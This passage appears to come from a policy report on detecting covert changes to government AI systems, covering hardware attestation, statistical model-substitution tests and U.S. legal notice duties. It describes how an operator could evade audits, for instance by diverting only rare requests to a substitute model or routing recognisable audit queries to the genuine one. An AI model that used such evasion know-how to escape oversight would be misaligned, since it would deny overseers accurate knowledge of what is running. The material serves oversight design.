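The methods so far check only stored files and the entries about them. The agency could pass these checks by keeping version 41 unaltered on disk while another model answered every request. Hardware attestation is meant to link the registered hash to the running system.

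*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build this for a language model using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Some Intel and AMD server processors and recent Nvidia AI chips have this built in. When the server starts, the processor hashes the core of the operating system and its start-up settings. A program that loads with them verifies the disk, and the software that runs the model hashes the weights.

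The processor then issues a signed report of what it measured at start-up. An overseer checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's keys and compares the measurements with known values. She should also send a new random number with each request and check that the report includes it, so that the agency cannot reuse an old report.

The weights can stay secret, because the overseer only needs to know that a model with a given name always has the same hash. But Cai and colleagues say that the software running the model needs to be open source. Otherwise, the overseer could confirm that an unknown program had not changed, but not that it hashed the weights correctly.

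The protection slows a busy server only slightly. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with 64 requests at a time, total output fell by about 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. With a single request, output fell by 15%.

Attestation covers only what the chip measures. In many systems, the application sends the system prompt to the model with each request, so editing the prompt would not change the attestation report. To make such edits detectable, the agency would have to load the prompt, filters and router inside the protected area and include their hashes in the report. Overseers also can't tell from one server's valid report what other servers are running.

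The overseer has to trust the chip manufacturer instead of the operator. Researchers have extracted signing keys from some processors, and anyone with such a key can forge reports. This is a bigger concern on a closed network, where the government keeps the machines in its own building. Someone also has to buy suitable hardware and agree to issue reports, and an agency with something to hide is unlikely to volunteer.

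### Tests through answers alone

An overseer without attestation can send requests to the system and study the answers. They can use the behavioural tests described earlier to check whether the system still refuses what it used to, and a model substitution test to check whether the registered model produced the answers.

Cai and colleagues tested whether classifiers could detect when a company advertises one model but secretly runs a cheaper one, such as a quantized copy, which stores each weight less precisely and so needs less memory. They trained the classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of several models, then tested them on 1,000 new answers from each. The classifiers picked the right version 49 to 52% of the time, which is about chance. Earlier work had reported about 98% accuracy in distinguishing models from different families, so the method may still detect a swap to a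 model from another family.

Asking the model to identify itself did not work well either. The models usually gave their family or developer, but they gave reliable answers to fewer than 5% of direct questions about their size or precision. Telling a model in its system prompt that it was Llama often made it claim to be Llama. Overseers can't rely on looking for identical answers, because even with random variation switched off, commercial services never exactly matched local copies of the same models on 100 test queries. Standard exams were little better, since a large Llama model scored 78.2% on one widely used set of questions and its quantized copy scored 77.8%.

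Cai and colleagues also tried a statistical test that compares a batch of answers from the service with one from a reference copy. The test measures how different the batches are, then shuffles the answers between them 1,000 times to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. They set it to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. On smaller models, it detected the quantized version less than 20% of the time, even when that version answered every request. It did better on larger models, but when the company sent only 20% of requests to the quantized version, the detection rate fell to about 5%, no better than the false alarm rate.

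Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this kind of partial diversion. The auditor runs the claimed model on her own computer and uses it to score each answer from the service. For every token, she calculates how surprising the model finds it, and compares that with the surprise the model would expect at that point:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

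In this formula, $s_t$ is the surprise of token $t$, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the expected value and variance of that surprise. An answer with a $z$ above 3 counts as unusual.

Honest services also produce unusual answers, because they set the model up differently. To allow for differences in temperature, a common setting that controls how varied the answers are, the auditor chooses the temperature that brings the total of the $z$ scores closest to zero, then counts the answers that are still unusual. To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues generated answers from the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate setups and chose a count that honest batches would exceed at most 5% of the time under any of those setups. In the four main experiments, the threshold was between five and eight unusual answers out of 200.

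They tried the test on 26 commercial services they judged honest, each running either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, two models with public weights. They simulated diversion by mixing in answers from other models. The table gives the results for the main substitute in each experiment, a close relative of the genuine model. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.

| Experiment | 5% diverted | 10% diverted | 25% diverted | 10% diverted, 400 requests | Highest false alarm rate |
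|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short answers | 9% | 33% | 73% | 62% | 3.5% |
| Qwen, long answers | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% | 0.2% |
| Gemma, short answers | 29% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Gemma, long answers | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6.9% |

The diversion columns show how often the test detected the substitution. Each test used 200 requests except where the table gives 400, and the false alarm rates are also for 200. A 200-request audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one AI chip. Models from other families were generally easier to detect. But when the answers were long, the test detected one substitute, the previous Qwen release running on its developer's own platform, at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them diverted.

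These results are TokenRhythm Technologies' own. The company chose which setups counted as legitimate, and the false alarm rates depend on its judgement that the 26 services were honest. Still, the rates are low enough to be practical. If an overseer ran monthly tests on the 282 generative AI uses that GAO counted at eleven agencies, a rate of 6.9% would produce about 19 false alarms a month. Most of the services had rates below 1%, which would produce fewer than three.

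An agency getting around a refusal would probably divert far fewer requests than a company trying to save money. Suppose the router sends only unreviewed termination notices to another model, and these make up 1% of the work. About two answers in a random batch of 200 would come from the substitute, but the test raises an alarm only if at least six answers are unusual. An overseer who knows what the system refused on Monday can test much more effectively by sending 200 of these notices, all of which the router would divert.

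That works only if the router can't recognise her requests and send them to the genuine model, an evasion Cai and colleagues also describe. Her requests should therefore come through ordinary staff accounts and look like ordinary files.

### The need for a reference copy

All these comparisons need some knowledge of how the registered model would have answered. The auditor needs the model's weights to run Mei and colleagues' test. Some services reveal the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, but when the researchers used only those probabilities, detection of the Qwen substitute in long answers fell from 69% to 8%. Many services reveal even less. According to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI offered the top 20 in March 2025 and Anthropic offered none.

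An inspector general can download a copy of an open-weight model. She usually can't get a copy of a closed model, since OMB discourages agencies from demanding the weights, but she could ask the developer to run her test requests on its own copy. If she suspects the agency, the developer is a fairly good witness, since it knows what it delivered and may have its own reasons to object to a change. If she suspects the developer, she needs a copy that a third party has held since the agency registered the model. On classified systems, the requests may be secret, so she would need a developer or third party with the right clearances.

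The agency could also save several thousand answers when it registers a version, so that the overseer could compare later answers with them. She would not need the model's weights, but comparing two batches of answers is the weaker kind of test. In Mei and colleagues' experiments with short answers, it caught essentially none of the 10% diversion when the thresholds were set to tolerate the same range of honest setups.

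A reference copy also needs the registered prompt. One service in the study openly added its own system prompt, and the test flagged the service in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. These are false alarms for a customer who only wants to know which model is running, but they suggest that an overseer could detect an undeclared prompt from a system's answers. However, that service's prompt affected ordinary requests. The administrator's two sentences might change only termination notices, so a test that uses ordinary requests could miss them.

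### The FBI's unrecorded searches

The FBI's record of its searches of communications collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has had missing entries. Section 702 lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and these often include messages of Americans in contact with them. The FBI must record its searches for Americans and justify each one in writing.

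The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) found that the FBI's main search system had a filter that bypassed these rules. After an initial search, an agent could choose a person from a list of participants and read that person's messages with a surveillance target. Nobody had treated this as a new search, so the system did not record it or require a justification.

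Justice Department lawyers learned of the filter around August 2024. They had no access to the system but sometimes watched agents use it. They concluded that choosing a participant was a search under the law, and told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. They could not check whether past uses had been proper, because no historical data existed. They thought that most uses had probably met the legal standard for searches, since each one narrowed an earlier search, but that many had probably broken the rules on approval and record-keeping. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025, changed the system to record each use, and later switched the filter back on.

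A Merkle tree would not have helped, because there were no entries to protect. The compliance figures did not reveal the gap either. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the inspector general put the FBI's compliance at 98.6% for the year to April 2025. Auditors could not have counted filter searches for most of that year, because the system was not recording them.

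The dispute continued after the FBI repaired the filter. In March 2026 the surveillance court criticised search filters that let analysts reach Americans' communications without the required approvals and records, IBTimes UK reports, citing Wired. The government missed a 13 September legal deadline to publish the ruling or a summary, and EPIC, a privacy group, has sued to obtain the ruling. Because it is still secret, the public can't tell whether it concerned the filter the inspector general described. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) gives a more favourable account. Citing a staff report by the government's privacy oversight board, it says the FBI now records and restricts each use of the filter as a separate search.

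The inspector general also asked the FBI to record every request for its deputy director's approval to search for politicians, journalists and certain other sensitive subjects, including requests he did not approve. The FBI declined, arguing that only approved requests lead to searches and that tracking the others would use resources without protecting anyone's privacy. The inspector general replied that a spreadsheet would be enough. A refusal record for an AI system would face the same objection, since a declined request produces no letter. But without a refusal record, nobody can see that the system wrote letters on Wednesday that it had declined to write on Monday.

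An agency's definition of a change could leave a similar gap, for instance if its software records edits to the prompt but not to the staff manual the model uses. An overseer is more likely to find the gap by sitting beside the administrator for an afternoon than by checking the log.

### Work done elsewhere, and false reasons

Passing every check doesn't prove that the registered system is doing the agency's work. If the manager takes the 4,000 files to an unregistered system instead, every hash still matches, the log is complete, the attestation report is correct, and outside tests find the right model.

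The agency could have the registered system sign each letter it writes, so that an auditor checking the posted letters would notice any without a signature. But the manager can say that clerks wrote the unsigned letters, and a clerk who copied text from another model's screen may agree.

The stated reason is no easier to test by technical means. The administrator's entry reads "Reviews have moved to another system", and her signature proves only that someone used her key to approve those words. She may believe them because the manager told her. To check the claim, an auditor has to go to the office that supposedly does the reviews and ask to see the 4,000 files.

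## Notice to inspectors general, legislatures and courts

An auditor will visit the office that supposedly does the reviews only if she has a reason to look at the administrator's entry. She might find the entry by chance, or a law could require the agency to tell her about it. Such laws differ mainly in whether the agency must wait after telling her and whether anyone can say no.

### Three kinds of duty

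A duty of notice requires an agency to tell an overseer about a change but doesn't give the overseer power to stop it. As with GSA's seven-day rule for contractors, the letters could go out before the notice.

A report-and-wait rule requires the agency to give notice and then wait a fixed period before it acts. With a 30-day wait, the agency would report the edit on Tuesday but could not send the letters until the 30 days had passed. During the wait, the inspector general could ask for the missing review files, and a committee could summon the manager. If neither acted, the edit would take effect when the wait ended.

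Prior approval means the change cannot take effect until someone else consents. If the approver never answers, the old prompt stays in place. Overseers are busy and short of staff, so it matters a great deal whether their silence lets a change through or blocks it.

Both stronger rules can do harm. Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts, and waiting a month for a fix could have been serious during an outbreak. With a month's wait, an agency that edits a prompt twice a week would have eight or nine edits waiting at any time. A wait is therefore practical only for a narrow set of changes, such as an edit that follows a refusal or weakens a safety setting.

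### Why a congressional committee cannot hold a veto

Jagdish Rai Chadha came to the United States as a student and stayed after his visa ran out in 1972. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, but the law at the time let either house of Congress cancel a suspension by its own vote, and the House of Representatives canceled Chadha's and five others. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down that power in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) explains that the Court considered the House's vote an act of legislation because it changed Chadha's legal rights. Legislation has to pass both houses and go to the President for signature or veto.

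Two weeks later the Court affirmed a ruling against a veto that both houses had to exercise together, because it also bypassed the President. Control by committee action was invalid for the same reason, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Vetoes After Chadha*. Congress also set up a board of nine of its members, serving "in their individual capacities", to review decisions about Washington's airports, but the Court rejected that too.

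A statute can't let the House Armed Services Committee block a new system prompt for the Pentagon's AI. GAO can't hold that power either, because Congress can remove its head, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. Inspectors general are in the executive branch, but the Inspector General Act bars them from running programmes, and one who had approved a change could hardly audit it afterwards. Prior approval would have to come from another executive official or, for changes that affect something a court already supervises, from a judge.

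Report-and-wait rules, which require an agency to report a change and wait before making it, remain lawful because the delay gives Congress time to respond but doesn't itself determine whether the change goes ahead. The Chadha opinion cited such rules with approval. To stop the change, though, Congress has to pass a law, which the President can veto to protect his own agency.

Arms sales show how hard it is for a legislature to use advance notice to stop the executive. The administration must tell Congress about large sales and then wait 15 or 30 days, depending on the buyer. In May 2019 it declared an emergency and skipped the wait for 22 sales worth about $8 billion, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Congress passed three resolutions against sales in the package, the President vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override him. Committee leaders have had more success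 objecting to sales privately, before the formal notice arrives.

Congress has also kept writing vetoes into law. A survey cited by the Congressional Research Service counted nearly 1,000 between the ruling and the end of 2013. No court would enforce them, but an agency may still ask a committee's permission if the committee helps set its budget.

The rule for bid protests suggests another design. When a losing bidder protests to GAO, the agency generally has to pause the contract while GAO reviews the protest, though GAO can only recommend a remedy. Two federal appeals courts upheld this pause, partly because it was short and officials could override it for urgent reasons. The federal appeals court in Washington struck down a similar pause for the area's airports, where the board decided when to trigger the delay and the airport authority could not override it.

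Congress could adapt the contracting rule to AI. If a claimant, an employee or a vendor complained that an edit had got around a refusal, the agency would restore the old configuration while GAO investigated. The agency's head could end this pause by certifying an urgent need in writing. The Supreme Court has never ruled on pauses of this kind, so the design carries some legal risk. It also would not help people who never hear about the edit, such as the claimants at the benefits agency.

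### Choices in drafting a notice duty

The best recipient depends on what the notice is meant to achieve. An inspector general can get the agency's files quickly and knows how it operates, but the President can dismiss her. A legislative committee can cut a budget but may have no staff who can interpret a system prompt. A court can refuse the government something it needs, but only in a matter already before the court. Sending the same notice to two recipients takes almost no extra work and makes the notice harder to suppress.

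According to the Congressional Research Service, a statute that sets a deadline can count calendar days or only days when Congress is in session, and people disagree about whether the first day counts. A wait of 30 calendar days that starts in late July falls mostly in the August recess. If only session days count, the same wait might last into October, which is a long time for an agency with a broken system.

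The notice also needs enough detail to prompt someone to look into the change. A notice that said only "System prompt updated" would meet a duty to report the change but give the inspector general no useful information. She needs the two sentences and the link to Monday's refusal. If the notice must also include a reason, the manager has to commit to an explanation that she can check.

Secrecy is harder to handle because many reporting laws require an unclassified notice but allow a classified annex, and an agency can put everything of interest in the annex. Committee members can still read it, but they can't easily discuss it with outside engineers who might tell them whether it makes sense.

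Most notice laws set no penalty for failing to give notice. In the Anthropic dispute, the Secretary of Defense sent committees six identical letters that lacked a required explanation, and faced no consequences. Congress can withhold money instead. Its defence policy act for 2026 withheld a quarter of the travel budget of the Secretary's office until the Pentagon handed over overdue reports and unedited video of strikes on suspected drug boats. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) notes that the Senate's draft for 2027 contains more such limits on travel funds.

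A tougher penalty would deny the change any legal effect until the agency reports it. On paper, the Congressional Review Act already does this for regulations, which cannot take effect until the agency has sent them to Congress and GAO. But the act also bars judicial review, and most courts have read that as preventing them from hearing complaints about missing reports. For AI, Congress could let a claimant challenge any letter that the agency generated with an unreported configuration. That would give 4,000 people a reason to enforce the rule. It could also void thousands of correct letters over a clerical slip, so the penalty should probably apply only when the unreported change weakened a safety setting.

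### Autonomous weapons

Congress has built the closest existing notice duties around *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input, from design to use. Senior officials must approve many of these weapons twice, before formal development and again before deployment, although the deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

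Nearly a year after the Pentagon issued the 2023 version of its autonomous weapons directive, it had not confirmed whether any weapon had gone through the directive's review, according to DefenseScoop's *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps* (2023). Congress responded through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy law it passes every year.

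The U.S. Congress' *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023) requires the Secretary to brief the defence committees within 30 days after modifying the directive, describing the change and giving the reasons. A year later, the U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* added a report, due every December from 2025 to 2029, that must list every lethal autonomous weapon that officials approved, exempted from review, had under review or did not approve.

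The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* then required written notice of each waiver within 30 days, explaining the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. It also extended the yearly report to cover legal reviews.

Each year's report lists the weapons that officials did not approve, so a committee that kept the reports could notice if reviewers turned down a weapon in 2026 and the deputy secretary exempted it from review in 2027. Few other reporting duties give an overseer enough information to make that comparison.

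The reports contain much less about software. The 2024 duty covers changes to the policy, not to the weapons, so the Pentagon could retrain the model that recognises targets without having to brief Congress. A retrained weapon would appear as a new item in the yearly report only if the retraining led to a new review. The military may also use a weapon approved on 1 January in combat for a year before the committees see its name in the report.

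The waiver rule also has gaps. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the Pentagon does not have to tell Congress when a waiver lasts longer than expected. An old waiver may also drop out of the yearly reports, because each report covers only the period since the last one. They suggest requiring a new notice for every extension and regular updates on waivers without an end date.

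The Pentagon may soon have to brief Congress on policy changes more often. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and would change more often, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. On 5 June the President ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. If the Pentagon met that deadline in early September, it had to brief the committees by early October, when the new policy could already have been in force for a month.

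### Cyber operations and covert action

The Pentagon has much less time to report some of its most secret work. Since late 2017, federal law has required the Secretary to notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation. The duty covers operations against countries or foreign terrorist groups outside publicly acknowledged hostilities, if the Pentagon itself judges that they carry a medium or high risk of, for example, wider damage or retaliation. Given that deadline, a week is ample time to describe a two-sentence passage in a prompt.

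However, the notice covers the operation, not the tools used in it. If a unit removed a model's guardrails in March and used the model in a sensitive operation in June, the June notice could omit the removal and still satisfy the law.

Covert action, in which the government hides its role in influencing events abroad, has an older and stricter rule. The President must approve each action in a written finding and normally tell the intelligence committees before it starts. He must also report any "significant change" to an approved action. When deciding whether a new step under an approved finding is significant enough to report, he must consider factors such as risk to life, cost and possible damage to foreign relations. This is one of the few federal laws that both require reports of changes to secret activity and provide a partial test for which steps to report.

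The history of the law on notifying Congress of covert actions shows how a notice duty can fail. In January 1986 President Reagan signed a finding on arms sales to Iran in which he told the CIA not to notify Congress. The intelligence committees learned about the sales ten months later, after a Lebanese magazine published the story. Congress tightened the law in 1991 to require written findings and ban retroactive ones, but a President can still delay notice if he later explains why.

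### New York's LOADinG Act

New York went further than Congress on automated decisions, at least for a few weeks. The LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government), as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2024, required state agencies to assess an automated decision system before using it, at least every two years afterwards, and before any material change that might alter its outcomes. Agencies had to send their assessments to the governor and the leaders of both houses of the state legislature at least 30 days before putting the system into use.

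A benefits agency in Albany would probably have had to assess Tuesday's edit before making it. It is less clear whether the agency would then have had to wait 30 days to make it, because the act measured that period from when a system was introduced.

In February 2025 the legislature amended the act and largely turned it into a disclosure law. The state's technology office must keep an inventory of AI systems, and agencies must publish lists of the automated tools they use in employment decisions. A legislator can learn from lists like these that a benefits agency uses AI, but not that its system has stopped checking for human review.

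| Duty | Who learns of it | When | Would it reveal a changed configuration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the autonomous-weapons directive | Defence committees | Within 30 days after | No |
| Waiver of the directive | Defence committees | Within 30 days after | Only if the change needed a waiver |
| Report on autonomous weapons | Defence committees | Yearly until the end of 2029 | Only if the change led to a new review |
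| Sensitive military cyber operation | Defence committees | Within 48 hours after | No |
| Covert action, or a significant change to one | Intelligence committees | Normally before | Only if it significantly changed the action |
| LOADinG Act as first signed | Governor and legislative leaders | 30 days before a system's first use | Yes, if it might alter outcomes |

### Recent defence acts and pending bills

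The NDAA for 2026 contains nearly two dozen AI provisions. Basumallik and colleagues reviewed the main ones and describe none that would require the Pentagon to tell Congress when it replaces a model or weakens its guardrails. The closest is Section 1533, which sets up a team to write standards for assessing the department's AI models. The team must brief the defence committees within 30 days of reaching certain milestones, but these are steps in its own work, such as finishing the standards.

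The timetable is also slow, with the standards due in June 2027 and the first assessments of major systems in January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. A system that forty analysts use to choose targets, for example, would not count as major.

Intelligence agencies have a broader duty under the National Security Act, which requires them to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant planned activities and significant failures. A cautious agency might report a change to an AI model under this rule, but its own leaders decide what is significant.

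The House passed its version of the NDAA for 2027 on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206. The bill would create a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate had not then begun debating its own version. What the programme recorded would depend on what the Pentagon counted as an incident. Staff might log a system's refusal as a fault and the removal of that refusal as the repair. That would at least leave a record of both, although the programme is meant to fix such problems and not to review whether the fixes were appropriate.

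The House bill would also create a framework for deploying new models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Faster deployment still allows for notice, since software can send one in seconds, but it leaves little time for a waiting period.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601 in September 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about any development that presents an acute national security risk. The Secretary would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees. Unlike the contract rules described earlier, this would send contractors' warnings beyond the agency that bought the system. But the bill concerns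 espionage, theft and sabotage, so if the Pentagon itself asked a contractor to loosen a filter, neither would see a security incident to report.

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which U.S. Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, deals with changes more directly. An approved weapon would need a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets "materially differ" from those officials had approved. The Pentagon would also have to test later changes to ensure they had not degraded critical safety features, and tell Congress every six months which weapons in use fell short of the act. This amounts to prior approval for changed software, but the approval would come from senior Pentagon officials, whom a determined Secretary could replace or pressure.

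Schiff's bill also includes a small report-and-wait rule, which would require the Pentagon to publish any revision of its ethical principles for AI at least 30 days before it took effect. The review of changed software has no such publication requirement, and it covers only weapons. A system that searches messages or drafts letters would need no new review, however much its configuration changed.

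The House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's bill, the *Federal A.I. Governance and Transparency Act of 2024* (2024), came closest to the register that this proposal needs. It would have required a public charter for every federal AI system that was high-risk or handled records about individuals. Agencies would have updated the charter after "any significant change". If a charter was classified, the agency could have sent it to congressional committees and its inspector general instead of publishing it. Inspectors general would have checked every two years whether agencies were keeping the charters up to date.

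The bill did not become law before that Congress ended. It set the deadline for updating a charter at "not less than 30 days after such change has been implemented", which, read literally, would have made agencies wait a month before updating it. The committee presumably meant "not later than". Even with that corrected, a charter would have described a system's purpose, training data and tests, but would have had no field for its prompt, its filters or the requests it had refused. Agencies could have kept the charters of national security systems secret without sending them to anyone.

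### Deeks's proposal for national security AI

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, takes up the hardest cases, those in national security. The title refers to two layers of secrecy: classification lets few outsiders see what national security agencies do, and the agencies now use AI whose reasoning even they can't fully follow. She worries that this makes it harder to check whether agencies act lawfully and competently, and whether they can justify their decisions.

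Deeks proposes that Congress pass a framework statute modelled on the law for covert action. The statute would identify high-risk uses of AI in national security and require presidential approval and notice to congressional committees for them. Committees would need to understand only the tools with the gravest consequences. She also looks for help outside the usual overseers, for instance from technology companies, which know their products and may object to some uses.

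The covert-action model has three advantages. A senior official has to sign, so nobody can later blame an unnamed administrator. The committees already have secure rooms and cleared staff. The model also requires significant changes to be reported, and for AI, Congress could define these to include a change that makes a system perform a task it had refused.

The comparison with covert action is weaker in other ways. A covert action starts with one decision that a President can sensibly make, whereas an AI system's behaviour may come from a hundred small edits, none of which would reach him. Presidential approval is also a good safeguard against officials who act without the President's knowledge, but a poor one against a President who wants the refusal removed. Oversight then depends on the committees, which the Reagan administration kept uninformed for ten months in 1986.

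Technology companies can help overseers only with what they can see. Anthropic could explain to a committee what Claude Gov does at delivery, but it can't see the prompts on the Pentagon's networks. So Deeks's statute would have to require the government to report later changes.

### What the surveillance court was told in 2009 and 2011

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has learned more than once that a large National Security Agency (NSA) system worked differently from the government's description. Two cases, from 2009 and 2011, are probably the best-documented examples of late notice about secret software, because the government later declassified the court's opinions.

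In May 2006 the court allowed the NSA to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who called whom and when, but not what they said. Analysts could search them only with phone numbers for which the agency had a reasonable, articulable suspicion of a link to terrorism. But the NSA also automatically compared each day's new records with an alert list of phone numbers. By January 2009 the list held 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which had met the court's standard.

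Justice Department lawyers discovered this at a briefing at the NSA on 9 January 2009, and the department told the court six days later. For more than two and a half years, the court had relied on a false description that the NSA had repeated in its own reports. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, told the court that nobody had a complete technical understanding of the system. He presented the error as a misunderstanding between the people who ran the software and those who described it.

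Judge Reggie Walton did not accept this as an excuse. In March 2009 he barred the NSA from searching the records without the court's approval for each search, except to deal with an immediate threat to life. The agency had to review the whole system and report back. The court restored its normal access in September.

The second case concerned the Section 702 programme, which also supplies the data that the FBI searches. The court had approved the programme since 2008. In May 2011 the Justice Department told the court that one part of the programme, which takes data from internet cables, sometimes collected whole bundles of messages when only one concerned a target. Some of the other messages were between Americans inside the country.

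Judge John Bates made the NSA find out how often this happened. Its staff examined a sample of about 50,000 bundles and single messages by hand. From the results, Bates estimated in October 2011 that the agency was acquiring tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. He ruled that the agency's procedures for handling the bundles violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and gave the government 30 days to correct them or stop.

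The NSA began separating the riskiest bundles from the rest, restricted who could use them and kept them for two years instead of five. Bates approved the new rules in November. In 2012 the agency deleted what it had collected from the cables under the old rules. Bates also observed that the government had disclosed three substantial misrepresentations about major programmes in under three years.

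In both cases the government reported its own error, which counts in its favour, though the court's rules also require it to correct a false statement as soon as it discovers one. That duty could apply to AI without any new law. If the government has told the court that a model screens out Americans' messages, and an engineer then changes the model so that it no longer does, the description on file becomes false. The government can correct it only if the engineer knows what the lawyers told the court or the lawyers know what the engineer did, and in 2009 neither side knew enough.

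### The inspectors general dismissed in 2025

Notice requirements also protect the people who receive notices. Since 2008 the law has required the President to tell both houses of Congress at least 30 days before removing an inspector general, and to explain why. This gives the inspector general time to finish or hand over an inquiry, and Congress time to ask what was under investigation.

Presidents got around the notice requirement by putting inspectors general on leave immediately. In April 2020 President Trump gave notice that he would remove Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, and that same day he put Atkinson on leave. Congress amended the law in 2022 to restrict such leave and to require detailed, case-specific reasons.

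On 24 January 2025 about 17 inspectors general received short emails dismissing them immediately because of "changing priorities". Congress had not received the required 30 days' notice or detailed reasons. Two senior members of the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Republican Charles Grassley and the Democrat Richard Durbin, wrote to the President asking for both. Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued.

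Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled in September 2025 that the President had plainly broken the law by removing inspectors general without the required notice to Congress, but she refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that the President could then send the notice, wait 30 days and lawfully remove them again.

The Senate confirmed replacements at several departments that year. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld money from the council that supports inspectors general across the government, and a shared website where the public reads their reports went offline. The budget office released some of the money after Republican senators objected.

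Reyes's reasoning would be a problem for any duty to give notice of an AI substitution. Suppose the benefits agency has the authority to edit its prompts and breaks the law only by failing to report Tuesday's edit. A court might find that failure unlawful but still leave version 42 running, because the agency could send the notice and make the same edit again. To avoid that, the statute would have to specify a remedy, such as requiring the agency to restore the old version and withdraw any letters it sent in the meantime.

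### Why some notices led to action

The surveillance court acted within months of each notice. The NSA needed the court to renew its permission for the phone records about every 90 days and its Section 702 approvals every year. Judges Walton and Bates could refuse to renew, or renew on stricter terms, without having to start a proceeding or win a vote.

The intelligence committees also knew about the phone records programme and its compliance problems, but Congress renewed the underlying law in 2010 and 2011 without ending the bulk collection. Many members may not have known what they were renewing. In 2011 the Justice Department prepared a written summary for all members, but the House Intelligence Committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the programme to the press in June 2013, and Congress ended it two years later. The secret notices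 had not been enough to bring that about, and the leak contributed to it along with a critical report from the government's privacy board and an appeals court ruling.

The notices to the court also contradicted sworn descriptions that the government had filed for years, and Walton could compare those descriptions with the alert list. The six letters about Anthropic gave the committees no explanation to check. Overseers could make a similar comparison with an AI register if each notice quoted the old prompt, the new one and the last refusal.

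Review by someone outside the programme also helped. The people running the alert list did not report the problem for more than two years, and Justice Department lawyers spotted it at a briefing. Lawyers from the same department found the FBI's unrecorded searches in much the same way, which is another reason to let an overseer's staff visit the people who use a system.

These few cases are not a fair sample. Notices that persuaded an agency to drop a plan would leave little public trace, and a committee that had a useful discussion about a cyber operation in 2021 can't disclose it. Still, the contrast between the court and the committees is hard to explain without the renewal dates.

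Congress could create such dates for AI without conflicting with Chadha. It could let an agency use a high-risk system for one year at a time, with the authority lapsing unless an official outside the agency renews it based on a sworn description of the configuration. No committee would vote on anything, and the agency could still make routine edits during the year. At the benefits agency, the description on file would include a check for human review. That description would be false by Tuesday afternoon, and the manager would need someone to swear to a new one before the year ended.

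## Does a visible replacement do any of refusal's work?

A law can require the benefits agency to report Tuesday's edit, but the report is worthwhile only if it serves a purpose that a clerk's refusal would have served. The argument that it does has six steps.

1. Officials who refused orders checked power partly by letting other people know what was going on.
2. An agency that quietly swaps a refusing AI system for a willing one keeps that information from everybody else.
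3. A record of the change can supply the missing information.
4. The record is complete and true.
5. An overseer notices the record and understands it.
6. The overseer can act on it, and does.

Steps 4 to 6 have to hold for each separate change, and if any one of them fails, the entry achieves nothing.

### What other people learn from a refusal

Most refusals probably inform nobody. An official who disagrees with an order often stalls or finds another job, and outsiders hear about it years later, if ever. So one could argue that refusals matter when they stop or delay what was ordered, and that any information they give outsiders is a by-product.

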